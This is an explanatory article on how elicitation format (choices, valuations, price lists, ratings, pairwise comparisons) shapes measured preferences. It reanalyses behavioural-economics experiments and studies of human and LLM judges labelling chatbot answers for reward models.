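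$$\frac{2}{\pi s^2}$$

which is 64% as much for the same $s$. It adds that much only if the sure sum equals the gamble's true value. If the sum is further away by twice the noise, the person's choice is nearly certain in advance, and it adds just 13% as much as a price would.

By the average noise figures, a perfectly aimed choice is worth about 0.7 certainty equivalents. By the medians, it is worth about 2.7. So even the question of which format tells more per answer depends on whether the few people with very noisy choices count in full. (The calculation also assumes that choosing between a gamble and a sure sum is as noisy as choosing between two gambles, which the experiment didn't test.)

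Bias matters more as the number of answers grows, because averaging reduces only the noise. Bids had an average bias of £5.85 and average noise of £4.41, which give a mean squared error of 53.7 after one bid and 36.2 after ten. More bids cannot reduce the error below 34.2. A researcher who can ask only one question might accept a small bias in return for less noise, but with a hundred questions almost any stable bias becomes the larger problem.

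### A second utility model

In the 2009 journal version, Hey and colleagues repeat the analysis with rank-dependent expected utility. In this theory, people weight prizes by decision weights instead of probabilities. These weights depend on both the probabilities and each prize's rank among the possible outcomes. For instance, someone might give too much weight to small chances of the best prize and too little to large ones.

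The estimate of $r$ now also depends on how Ruth weighs probabilities. Her certainty equivalent of £10 for an even chance of £40 implied an $r$ of 0.5, but if she treats the 50% chance as though it were 42%, the same £10 implies an $r$ of 0.63. An analyst who uses the wrong theory may therefore mistake errors in the model for biases and noise.

The additional theory doesn't remove the difficulty of separating noise from preferences. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, shows that random variation in a person's utility function can make their average certainty equivalents look like those of someone with decision weights. Suppose that a person obeys expected utility theory but has an $r$ of 0.5 half the time and 2 the other half:

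| Chance of £40 | Certainty equivalent if $r = 0.5$ | Certainty equivalent if $r = 2$ | Average | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.40 | £12.65 | £6.52 | £4 |
| 90% | £32.40 | £37.95 | £35.17 | £36 |

On average, this person seems to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, although they never distort a probability. Noise can't produce this pattern in Hey and colleagues' model, because the model holds $r$ fixed and adds an error to the price that averages zero. The pattern comes from noise, but it would appear as bias under expected utility and as decision weights under the rank-dependent theory.

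The journal version again reports that noise is generally lowest for choice. This ranking may not hold in other experiments. O'Donoghue and colleagues see no reason to assume that formats are equally noisy, and later evidence suggests that choice can be the noisier format.

The advice on bias changes more. The working paper recommends the choice format to anyone who knows nothing about the individual, and suggests that applied researchers reconsider their reliance on matching and pricing. In 2009 Hey and colleagues advised using preferences only in the context in which they were elicited, and keeping the bias in prices in mind when predicting. As with the gap between buying and selling prices, an average correction would not be enough to convert one person's answers from one format to another. For a bid of £20, the working paper's average correction adds £5.85, but individual corrections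 range from subtracting £1.77 to adding £18.89.

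## A 2026 reanalysis of 747 choice and valuation experiments

Researchers usually compare the share of people who choose the safer of two options with the share whose valuations favour it. If the two shares differ reliably, they conclude that procedure invariance has failed. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that this test is wrong, because a stable preference will produce different shares whenever one format is noisier than the other. They reanalysed 747 comparisons of choices and valuations to see how many of the apparent failures remain once the test allows for unequal noise.

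### How unequal noise can look like caution

Ruth's gamble, a 50% chance of £40, is worth £10 to her. Suppose an experimenter offers her a choice between the gamble and a sure £9. Her judgement of the gamble's value varies around £10 with a standard deviation of £2, and she takes the £9 whenever that judgement falls below £9. When she writes down a certainty equivalent, the standard deviation is only £1. If $y$ is the sure sum, $v$ is her true value, and $s_c$ and $s_v$ are the noise in choices and valuations, the chances that each format favours the sure sum are

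$$P_c = \Phi\left(\frac{y - v}{s_c}\right), \qquad P_v = \Phi\left(\frac{y - v}{s_v}\right)$$

With these numbers, $P_c$ is $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%, and $P_v$ is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. Ruth appears nearly twice as likely to prefer the safe £9 when she chooses as when she states a value, although she values the gamble at £10 in both formats and neither format is biased.

The apparent difference changes direction if the experimenter offers more than £10:

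| Sure sum | Takes it in a choice | Favours it by valuation | Ruth seems more cautious in |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7 | 7% | 0.1% | Choices |
| £9 | 31% | 16% | Choices |
| £10 | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| £11 | 69% | 84% | Valuations |
| £13 | 93% | 99.9% | Valuations |

Noise pulls a share towards 50%, so the noisier format makes an unattractive option look better and an attractive one look worse. The same reasoning applies to preference reversal experiments.

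Schmidt and Hey had already asked in 2004 whether preference reversals were errors, and attributed a large part of them to mistakes in pricing. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, were less inclined to attribute reversals to noise. They found regular patterns within choices and within valuations, but the two tasks seemed to involve different ways of thinking. O'Donoghue and colleagues add limits on how far apart noise alone can push the two shares.

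### How far apart the shares can be

The limits depend on what one assumes about the noise, and there are none if the errors only have to average zero. Suppose Ruth perceives the gamble as worth £12 three quarters of the time and £4 the rest of the time. The average is still £10, but she turns down a sure £11 in three choices out of four. If her valuations contain only small errors, almost all of them are below £11 and so favour the sure amount.

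O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore first assume that noise is symmetric, so that an error of +£2 is as likely as one of −£2. As in the road-safety problem, each person must then favour the same option more than half the time in both formats. A group's majority can still differ between formats, because its members can differ in both their preferences and their noise. Suppose half the group prefers the safer option. They always choose it, but their valuations are so noisy that only half favour it. The other half prefers the riskier option and always values it more highly, but chooses at random. The safer option is then favoured in 75% of choices and 25% of valuations, and this gap of 50 percentage points is the largest possible under symmetric noise.

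That example works only if people who prefer the safer option are noisy in one format and everyone else is noisy in the other. The second assumption, that noise is independent of preference, rules this out. Under this assumption, if 75% of people choose the safer option, at least 37.5% of valuations must favour it.

The third assumption is that people's indifference values are spread symmetrically around their average. The group then behaves like a single person with symmetric noise, and both shares must be on the same side of 50%, though they need not be equal. If preferences also cluster around a single peak and one format is consistently noisier, the shares are equal only when the sum on offer equals the average indifference value. Researchers rarely know that value in advance, so they should expect the shares to differ even when preferences are stable.

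### What the 747 comparisons show

The 747 "experiments" come from fewer than 50 studies, because O'Donoghue and colleagues usually count each pair of options as a separate experiment. They took 314 from 42 preference reversal studies, using a meta-analysis by Lu (2026) and checking its figures against the original publications. Another nine come from three studies that compare single choices with lists of choices. The remaining 424 come from two studies that O'Donoghue and Sprenger wrote with McGranaghan and colleagues (2024 and 2026). In those two studies, the same people made choices and gave valuations, but the studies were designed to investigate other questions about risk.

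On the usual test, the data support the common view that choices make people look more cautious. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments. The results differ under the new limits. The table shows how many experiments fall outside each limit and, in brackets, the share that do so by a statistically significant margin.

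| Assumptions besides stable preferences | What the shares must do | Earlier experiments | McGranaghan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in both formats | Be equal | (67%) | (55%) |
| Symmetric noise | Differ by no more than 50 points | 11% (3%) | 1% (0%) |
| Symmetric noise, independent of preference | Stay within a narrower region | 16% (9%) | 4% (0.5%) |
| The same, and symmetric preferences | Be on the same side of 50% | 45% (20%) | 23% (12%) |

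Even under the strictest of the new limits, 80% of the earlier experiments and 88% of the others are statistically compatible with stable preferences. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the test for this limit rejects stability only if one share is significantly above half and the other significantly below it. The earlier experiments had an average of 96 people making choices, and with that many, a choice share must reach about 58% to be significantly above half. An experiment of that size would therefore count as compatible with stable preferences even if 57% of people chose the safer option and only 10% of valuations favoured it.

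Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment would pass too. Their students chose the P bet 51% of the time, but at most 12% of their prices favoured it. These shares are on opposite sides of 50%, but 51% of 1,038 choices is not significantly more than half. Noise alone could explain the result if the true choice share were, for example, 49%. If preferences and noise follow normal distributions, the spread of the choices would then have to be about 47 times that of the prices. The limits permit this because they do not restrict how noisy a format can be, but it is hard to believe of students who said on average that their preferences were fairly strong.

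O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on two shares has little power to detect instability. More detailed data allow them to use stronger tests.

### Comparing people with their own valuations

For the McGranaghan data, O'Donoghue and colleagues could estimate the average indifference value for each gamble from the valuations. Under their assumptions, most people should choose the gamble when the sure sum is below that value and the sure sum when it is above. They did. People chose the safer option 36% of the time when the offer was below the average valuation and 65% of the time when it was above. (Some questions varied a prize and not a sure sum, but the reasoning is the same.)

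A stricter test uses only people whose own valuation was close to the offer. These people need not split evenly between the gamble and the money, because their valuations contain noise and their true values therefore tend to be closer to the average (regression towards the mean). Suppose that people's true values for a gamble average £12 with a standard deviation of £2, and that the noise in their valuations also has a standard deviation of £2. If someone writes £9, which is £3 below average, the best guess is that half of this shortfall is noise and their true value is £10.50. They should therefore usually choose the gamble over a sure £9. By the same reasoning, someone who writes £15 should usually take a sure £15.

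Of the 68,448 pairs of answers, 3,280 had a valuation this close to the offer. When the offer was above average, 63% of people chose the safer option, as predicted. When the offer was below average, fewer than half should have done so, but 55% did. Across both groups, which are of similar size, the share was 59%. So people who seemed indifferent from their valuations tended to choose the safer option. Unequal noise doesn't easily explain this, but it could still be compatible with stable preferences. The prediction requires valuations to be spread symmetrically, and these were not, since half of them were at least \$2.77 above the average.

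### Why several offers help to separate bias from noise

A single choice share cannot show whether a format shifts people's values or only adds noise. If 40% of people take a sure £9, their indifference values could average £10 with a wide spread or £9.50 with a narrower one. If the values are normally distributed, a second offer is enough to determine both the average and the spread. For example, if 69% of the same people would take £12, the average must be £10 and the standard deviation £4.

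McGranaghan and colleagues' data contain 84 groupings in which the gamble and valuation question stay the same but the choice offers vary. Each person faced only one of the four or six offers, so the choice curve describes the group. For each grouping, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated the average indifference value in choices and in valuations and tested whether the two were equal. They rejected equality in 77% of groupings with one estimation method and 82% with the other, although the same data rarely failed the test of shares.

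Choices implied more caution than valuations in 54% or 48% of groupings, depending on the method, and less caution in the rest. This seems to conflict with the finding that the safer option did better in choices in 80% of the experiments. The offers may explain part of the discrepancy, because about 70% of the observations involved an offer below the average valuation, and noisier choices look more cautious in those cases, as Ruth's example shows. Unlike a simple comparison of shares, the structural test accounts for the position of each offer.

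The differences depend on the kind of options people compared:

| Comparison | Groupings | Average difference | Difference in expected value | Chance of choosing the safer option when valuations imply indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum or a gamble with two outcomes | 14 | \$5.28 | \$2.03 | 62% |
| Sure sum or a gamble with three outcomes | 20 | −\$16.14 | −\$3.27 | 37% |
| Two gambles with two outcomes each | 50 | −\$0.59 | −\$0.45 | 50% |

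A positive difference means choices were more cautious. The difference in the third column can refer to a prize that people win only some of the time, so the fourth column multiplies it by the chance of winning. The last column gives the estimated response of someone with an average valuation to an offer equal to that valuation. Stable preferences would imply 50%.

In the first row, the options might be \$15 for certain or a 50% chance of \$30. In the second, the gamble might give a 10% chance of \$30, an 80% chance of \$15 and a 10% chance of nothing. Choices were more cautious than valuations for the simpler gamble, in line with the traditional view, but less cautious for the more complicated one, where the gap was larger.

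The difference between choices and valuations also depended on the odds. Choices tended to be more cautious than valuations when the riskier option had a low chance of winning relative to the safer one, and less cautious when that chance was high. Raising the relative chance from 10% to 90% changed the difference by about \$17. Valuations would produce this kind of pattern if they drifted towards the middle of a range, as in the noisy-coding example with the 20% and 80% gambles.

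The size of these differences depends on the normal distribution being roughly right, which looks doubtful for the gambles with three outcomes. In the choice data for those gambles, the top prize at which people would switch to the gamble averaged \$17, with a standard deviation of \$51. If those estimates were right, more than a third of people would accept the gamble even if its top prize were a loss. More plausibly, people's choices hardly responded to the size of the prize, so their average indifference point is very uncertain. One of the two estimation methods also failed to converge in eight of the 84 groupings.

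### Are choices noisier than valuations?

The same estimates conflict with Hey and colleagues' finding that choice is generally the least noisy format. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' analysis, indifference values had an average standard deviation of \$28 in choices and \$13 in valuations. Both figures include real differences between people. If preferences are stable, those differences are the same in both formats, so the extra spread in choices must be noise.

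The model also allows a rough estimate of the noise itself. With stable preferences and independent errors, the covariance between the two formats equals the variance of the preferences. The square root of that covariance averages about \$11. Subtracting the variance of preferences from each total gives

$$s_c \approx \sqrt{28.3^2 - 11.0^2} \approx 26, \qquad s_v \approx \sqrt{12.9^2 - 11.0^2} \approx 7$$

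Using medians instead of averages gives about \$22 for choices and \$10 for valuations. These figures combine summaries of very different groupings, so they show only the rough size of the gap. Choices would be two to four times as noisy as valuations, whereas for the typical person in York they were about half as noisy.

The analyses disagree partly because they count different things as noise. Hey and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of their 24 participants, which let them treat a person's regular habit of bidding too low as bias. McGranaghan and colleagues' participants made only one choice for each valuation question. If a participant leans towards the safe option every time she chooses, but not when she states a value, her habit adds to the spread of choices and so counts as choice noise, even though she might make the same choice if asked again.

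Pooling people also gives more influence to those who choose at random. Suppose that four fifths of a group have indifference values with a standard deviation of \$14 and the other fifth flip a coin. Then 16% of the whole group take an offer \$20 below the average indifference value, and 84% take one \$20 above it. A normal curve through these two points has a standard deviation of about \$20, compared with \$14 for most of the group. In Hey and colleagues' results, a few people with extremely noisy choices similarly raised the average noise for choice far above the median. Choice could therefore be the more precise format for most people and still look noisy in pooled data. O'Donoghue and colleagues' analysis doesn't test this explanation.

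The tasks also differed. Hey and colleagues' participants had to come up with a price for each gamble themselves, while McGranaghan and colleagues used price lists, in which people make an ordered series of choices and their valuation is the point where they switch. Seeing the sums in order makes it easier to answer consistently. The complexity of the gambles seems to matter more for choices than for valuations. The standard deviation in choices was about 1.5 times that in valuations for a sure sum against a gamble with two outcomes, twice for two such gambles, and 3.3 times for the gambles with three outcomes.

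Each ranking also depends on an assumption that the data put in doubt. Hey and colleagues assumed that choices are unbiased, so a conflict between someone's choices and prices could raise that person's estimated choice noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that choices are noisier only if they assume stable preferences, and their own test rejects that assumption in about 80% of groupings. If people's preferences vary more when they choose than when they state values, some of the extra spread in choices isn't noise.

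Repeating both kinds of question with the same large group of people would give a more direct answer. Changes in a person's answers to the same question would measure noise without any assumption about whether the formats agree. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and valuations from each person, partly because neither format is clearly less biased. They found a fairly strong connection between the two, with the middle half of their correlation estimates running from 0.31 to 0.42. These are lower bounds because they don't correct for noise, but Chapman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between bids and asks even after such a correction.

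### A single choice against the same choice in a list

Price lists consist of binary choices, so one might expect each row to get the same answer as a separate question would. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, tested this with 571 online workers. Some chose between \$3 for certain and an 80% chance of \$4. Others saw the same choice as row 11 of a 26-row list in which the chance of winning \$4 fell from 100% to 50%. In a second version, both options were gambles, a 50% chance of \$3 and a 40% chance of \$4. The share choosing the riskier option was:

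| Options | Separate choice | Same choice in a list |
|---|---|---|
| \$3 for certain, or an 80% chance of \$4 | 23% | 45% |
| A 50% chance of \$3, or a 40% chance of \$4 | 30% | 38% |

The first difference is highly significant and the second is not. Freeman and colleagues suggest that the list takes away the special appeal of a sure thing. Only one randomly selected row determines the payment, so taking \$3 in one row does not guarantee \$3. In a list of two rows, someone who picks a 90% chance of \$4 in the first row has a 5% chance of leaving with nothing even if she takes the sure \$3 in the second, because there is a 50% chance that the first row counts and then a 10% chance that she wins nothing. Someone who would accept a lower expected payoff for complete certainty has less reason to do so here.

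This requires people to think about the list as a whole. If they treat each row as if it were the only question, the payment rule should make no difference. Freeman and colleagues also found only weak direct evidence of a preference for certainty. Among the 42 people who answered both questions as separate choices, 19% took the sure \$3 in the first but the riskier gamble in the second, the pattern such a preference would produce, while about 10% did the opposite. With so few people, the difference could be chance.

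The finding matches O'Donoghue and colleagues' results for a sure sum against a two-outcome gamble, where choices were more cautious than valuations from lists. It also matches their results for two gambles, where there was no consistent difference. It doesn't match their results for a sure sum against a three-outcome gamble, where valuations were more cautious than choices. Not every study of simple gambles finds more cautious choices. In an experiment by Brown and Healy (2018), 44% of people picked the safer option in a separate choice and 48% in a list.

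Unequal noise could in principle explain Freeman and colleagues' result. People chose the safer option in 77% of separate choices and 55% of list answers. Both shares are above half, so the experiment satisfies even the strictest limit. But if the noise is normally distributed, its spread in the lists would have to be nearly six times that in the separate choices. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, stable preferences would require choices to be noisier than lists. Unequal noise can therefore explain both results only if something about the people or the tasks reversed which format was noisier.

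Freeman and colleagues call a single paired choice the "gold standard" for revealing a preference, because a preference is by definition a comparison of two options. But a single choice reveals little, so experimenters use lists. Freeman and colleagues recommend a compromise, in which most people complete a list and a separate group answers one of its rows as a single choice. If the two groups respond differently to that row, the researcher knows that the list has shifted the answers or changed the noise, but not which.

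Bouchouicha, Vieider and Wu, in *Choice lists and ‘standard patterns’ of risk-taking*, also compared lists with the binary choices they contain and found systematic effects of context. In a 2026 working paper with Oprea, they give an explanation based on noisy coding, which Shubatt and Yang apply to valuation tasks. As O'Donoghue and colleagues describe it, lists and separate choices make different demands on people's imprecise perceptions of value, so the noise causes bias as well as scatter.

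If this is right, the structural test's rejections don't mean that people lack a stable preference. The test compares the average indifference values that two formats produce. If Ruth and everyone like her valued the gamble at £10 throughout, but the list raised their answers to £12 on average, the test would reject stable preferences.

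## Ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer has no market price, so developers ask people, or another AI model, to rate answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the choice between ratings and comparisons is the largest decision in collecting preference data, and developers commonly train on comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover reported that the two formats disagree about which answer is better in nearly 60% of pairs, but most of those disagreements involve a tie in one of the formats.

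### One set of answers, two formats

Alpaca-7B, an early open language model tuned to follow instructions, wrote the answers, five for each of about 5,200 instructions. In the rating format, an annotator saw one answer and scored it from 1 to 7. In the comparison format, an annotator saw two answers to the same instruction and picked the better one. The guidelines for both formats mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

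Most of the labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. For 500 pairs of answers, Bansal and colleagues also hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen people rated the answers and another thirteen compared them, with four people labelling each item.

People who compared two answers could call them equal, using a button labelled with an instruction to do so sparingly. GPT-3.5-Turbo had no such option. It judged every pair in both orders, and Bansal and colleagues recorded "equal" whenever its pick changed with the order. Only the human ties are therefore judgments that the two answers were equal.

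To compare the formats, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences, with the higher-rated answer winning and equal ratings counting as a tie. For the human data, they combined three annotators' judgments, using the majority verdict for comparisons and, it appears, the average score rounded to a whole number for ratings. They counted the formats as consistent only if both gave exactly the same result.

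| Result | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The last three rows add up to the total disagreement between ratings and comparisons, 59.4% for people (allowing for rounding) and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) In about three quarters of the human disagreements, and 85% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, one format gives a tie and the other doesn't. Reversals, where the ratings favour one answer and the comparison favours the other, make up 14% of all pairs for people and 9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

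Reversals look more serious as a share of the pairs in which both formats produced a winner. The winners differed in 34% of those pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, while chance would give 50%. Overall agreement is also not far above chance. The two formats agreed on 40.6% of the human pairs, and would have agreed on 33% if they were unrelated but kept their own shares of ties and wins.

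### How rounding creates disagreement

Suppose Ruth is now an annotator and thinks one answer deserves 5.4 and another 4.7. The form accepts only whole numbers, so she gives both a 5 when she rates them separately. When she sees them together, she picks the first. Under the counting rule, this is a disagreement, although her opinion of the two answers never changed.

If the better answer is $d$ points ahead, with $d$ below 1, and answers are equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, the chance that both receive the same rating is

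$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - d$$

Two answers 0.3 points apart will tie 70% of the time. The share of ties in a whole dataset therefore depends on how far apart its answers are. For an annotator with no noise and no bias, who always picks the better answer in a comparison, the apparent disagreement between formats would be:

| True gaps between the answers, evenly spread | Pairs with tied ratings, all counted as disagreements |
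|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 point | 50% |
| From 0 to 2 points | 25% |
| From 0 to 4 points | 12.5% |

Alpaca-7B's answers were probably similar in quality, since one model wrote all five answers to each instruction. The annotators also mostly used the upper part of the scale, giving about 80% of the answers more than 4 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly gave 5 or 6, and people often gave the maximum of 7, after which they could not rate a better answer any higher.

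Combining annotators' scores adds more rounding, which can hide a difference. Scores of 5, 5 and 6 average 5.33, and scores of 4, 5 and 5 average 4.67, so both answers get a 5. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. Answers worth 5.45 and 5.55 get a 5 and a 6, though someone comparing them might reasonably call them equal. This could account for some of the ties that appear only in comparisons.

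But rounding can't reverse the order of two answers, so the reversals must come from noise, or from people valuing different things when they rate answers than when they compare them.

Ties also matter for training, because the usual loss for comparisons requires a winner. A developer who converts ratings into preferences therefore has to discard the ties, which would have been 57.4% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another method, used for the UltraFeedback dataset, which pairs the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen answer that had a lower score. Both methods discard the size of the difference between ratings. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, a correct answer about Manchester United's top goalscorer got a 7 and a wrong one got a 1. After conversion, that pair has the same label as a pair rated 7 and 6.

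Some newer datasets define comparisons in terms of ratings. In the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an answer is "better" if it is one or two points more helpful than the other, and "much better" if it is at least two points more helpful. If ratings and comparisons agree in such a dataset, that may be partly because annotators followed the guidelines.

### Comparisons also disagree with comparisons

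Interpreting the 59.4% disagreement between formats requires knowing how much people disagree within one format. Bansal and colleagues checked the fourth annotator's comparison against the majority of the other three, giving one point for a match and half a point if only one side had said "equal". The average agreement score was 62.7%.

The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats, the sum of 40.6 points for exact matches and half of the 45.0 points for ties in only one format. By this measure, comparisons agreed with ratings about as well as they agreed with other comparisons.

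There is no clear difference under the stricter counting rule either. An average of 62.7% is possible if 37% of the fourth annotators picked the opposite answer and nobody disagreed about a tie. It is also possible if 75% of the labels differed, always because one of the two labels was "equal". The disagreement between formats therefore lies between 37% and 75%, so the average alone isn't enough to show that changing the format adds to it.

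But the fourth annotator was a single person, whereas the check across formats used three people on each side. Combining three labels should reduce noise and raise agreement, so we would expect agreement across formats to be above 62.7% if both formats measured the same thing equally well. Noisy ratings may have lowered it. A fourth annotator's rating differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on average, while in pairs where the ratings produced a winner, the two answers were typically only 1.3 to 1.6 points apart. The experiment did not measure how well people repeat their own answers in each format.

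Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. After conversion, these ratings disagreed with the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Both formats used the same scale, so the number of points on it can't be the only cause of disagreement between formats. Seeing the answers together may have changed what annotators looked for, which is how Bansal and colleagues explain it. But a second round of separate ratings might have disagreed with the first about as often, and without one it is hard to know how much of the 58% came from the change of format.

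### Noise or different preferences?

Independent mistakes could produce all the reversals. If each format picked the truly better answer 78% of the time among pairs where both formats picked a winner, the two would disagree on $2 \times 0.78 \times 0.22 \approx 34\%$ of those pairs, which matches the human data.

The reversals also tended to occur in pairs with closer ratings, as the probit model would predict. The human ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when the comparison agreed with them and 1.28 points when it reversed them. However, a small shift in what people value would also reverse mainly the close pairs, just as a small change in the weights reversed only some choices in the road-safety example.

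Lichtenstein and Slovic could separate these explanations better because they knew in advance which gamble had the larger prize, and most reversals favoured that gamble. "Response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels, so counting which one the reversals favour would be meaningless here. One would have to sort the answers by some feature and check whether one format consistently favours it. Bansal and colleagues did this for length and found no preference. In comparisons, the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length.

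Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators for their reasons. According to the abstract, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. The examples in the appendix show the opposite. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and neither answer followed them all. Two of the three people who compared the answers picked the longer one, and one of them called the shorter answer "kind of boring in comparison". The raters gave the longer answer a 2 for breaking the rules and the shorter one a 4. The main text describes this pair in the same way, which contradicts the abstract.

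In another example, the task was to explain what *Age of Empires* is from a long text about the video games. All three people who compared the answers chose the more detailed one. The raters gave that answer 4 and the other 5, complaining that the detailed answer copied the text and broke off mid-sentence. The other answer also broke off, because Alpaca-7B had a length limit. A fault that both answers share gives someone comparing them no reason to prefer either, but a rater still has to decide how many points to take off for it.

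These explanations come from a separate exercise with 50 instructions, and the paper prints only six of the pairs, so we can't tell from them which pattern is more common. They also come from different people, and a person who likes detail might have preferred the longer answer in either format.

### The format of the evaluation can change the winner

Stronger evidence of a systematic difference comes from reward models trained on each format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, a method called best-of-n selection. Annotators judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the selected answer won, counting a tie as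 half a win.

When people judged by comparison, a randomly chosen Alpaca-7B answer won 33.9% of the time. The win rate rose by 5.3 points to 39.2% when the model trained on ratings selected the answer, and by 11.2 points to 45.1% when the model trained on comparisons selected it. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5 points for the model trained on ratings and about 4 for the one trained on comparisons. A developer who evaluated the models by comparison would conclude that comparisons make much better training data, while one who used ratings would see no advantage.

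Ties could explain part of this change. A tie counts as half a win, so a format with more ties shrinks the gains by pulling every win rate towards 50%. If ratings turned 40% of the results into ties at random, a gain of 11.2 points would fall to 6.7. But the gain of the model trained on ratings should also have shrunk, and it hardly did. Sampling error may also contribute, because a win rate measured on 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between 4 and 5 points is negligible, and the human results on their own don't show that evaluation by rating favours training on ratings.

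Bansal and colleagues' further tests suggest that it may. They repeated the comparison with reward models built on a different language model, RoBERTa-Large, and with a version of Alpaca-7B fine-tuned on the selected answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. The table shows how many points higher the win rate was after training on comparisons than after training on ratings.

| Test | Judge | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
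|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, Alpaca-7B reward models | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best of 64, RoBERTa-Large reward models | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted into preferences | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, the format used for training did better when the judge used it too. Both reward models in the third row were trained with the same loss, so that result can't be due to a difference in training method. Ties can't account for the change of sign either, since they only shrink a difference.

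Random errors in the training labels should weaken a reward model whether the judge rates answers or compares them, but the effect of a systematic bias can depend on the judge's format. If GPT-3.5-Turbo prefers a confident tone when it compares answers but not when it rates them, the reward model trained on comparisons will learn to select confident answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo will favor them again when it judges by comparison. The results fit this kind of bias, although the individual differences are small relative to the sampling error and two of the rows share a reward model.

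### Newer judges and different pairs

Bansal and colleagues had already tried other AI judges and found that disagreement between formats was 54% for a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 50% for GPT-4, with a margin of error of about 4 points. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used the same counting rule with ratings from 1 to 5 and found much lower disagreement for most models. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and also compare them, with ties allowed.

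| Judge | Experiment | Source of the answers | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Bansal and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | 58% |
| GPT-4 | Bansal and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | 50% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wang and colleagues | Many different models | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | Many different models | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Wang and colleagues | Many different models | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Wang and colleagues | Many different models | 59% |
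| GPT-5 | Landesberg | Llama models, mostly of similar quality | At least 56% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's figure is 58% in one experiment and 24% in the other, most likely because the experiments used different sets of answers. Wang and colleagues balanced their dataset so that every score level was equally common. As a result, many pairs are several points apart, and rounding seldom turns such pairs into ties. The prompts and scales also differed. The table therefore isn't evidence that the gap shrank as models improved, and within Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was slightly less consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

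Landesberg doesn't report how often the two formats disagreed, but the ties imply a minimum. GPT-5's scores tied in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs and its comparisons in 3.9%, so at least 55.9% of pairs (59.8 − 3.9) had tied scores but a winner in the comparison. The same subtraction gives a minimum of only about 10% for Bansal and colleagues' data, where ties were common in both formats but often occurred in different pairs.

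GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on a scale of 0 to 100, so the scale prevents fewer ties than it could. Wang and colleagues found that a 100-point scale reduced GPT-4o's disagreement from 28% to 24%. They also replaced the single score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if a judge gives a 4 a probability of 60% and a 5 a probability of 40%, the answer gets 4.4 instead of 4. With both changes, GPT-4o's disagreement was still 22.6%, so finer scores removed only a small part of it.

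In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 could often detect a difference between answers that it scored equally. In 3,662 pairs, its scores tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When it compared those answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference labels in 78.5% of cases. Across all pairs, choosing by comparison achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, while choosing by score achieved 21.1%. These figures were raised by 500 easy pairs that each included a deliberately bad answer.

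That advantage did not hold for every task. When GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had to choose the best of four answers on a fixed budget, comparing every pair worked less well than scoring each answer. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports no significant overall difference in agreement with reference labels between direct comparisons and preferences converted from scores. Many of the models gave every answer the same score, which made their converted preferences useless. But Qwen 2.5 72B did vary its scores, and when it judged coherence, its converted preferences agreed with the labels more than its direct comparisons did (0.35 against 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

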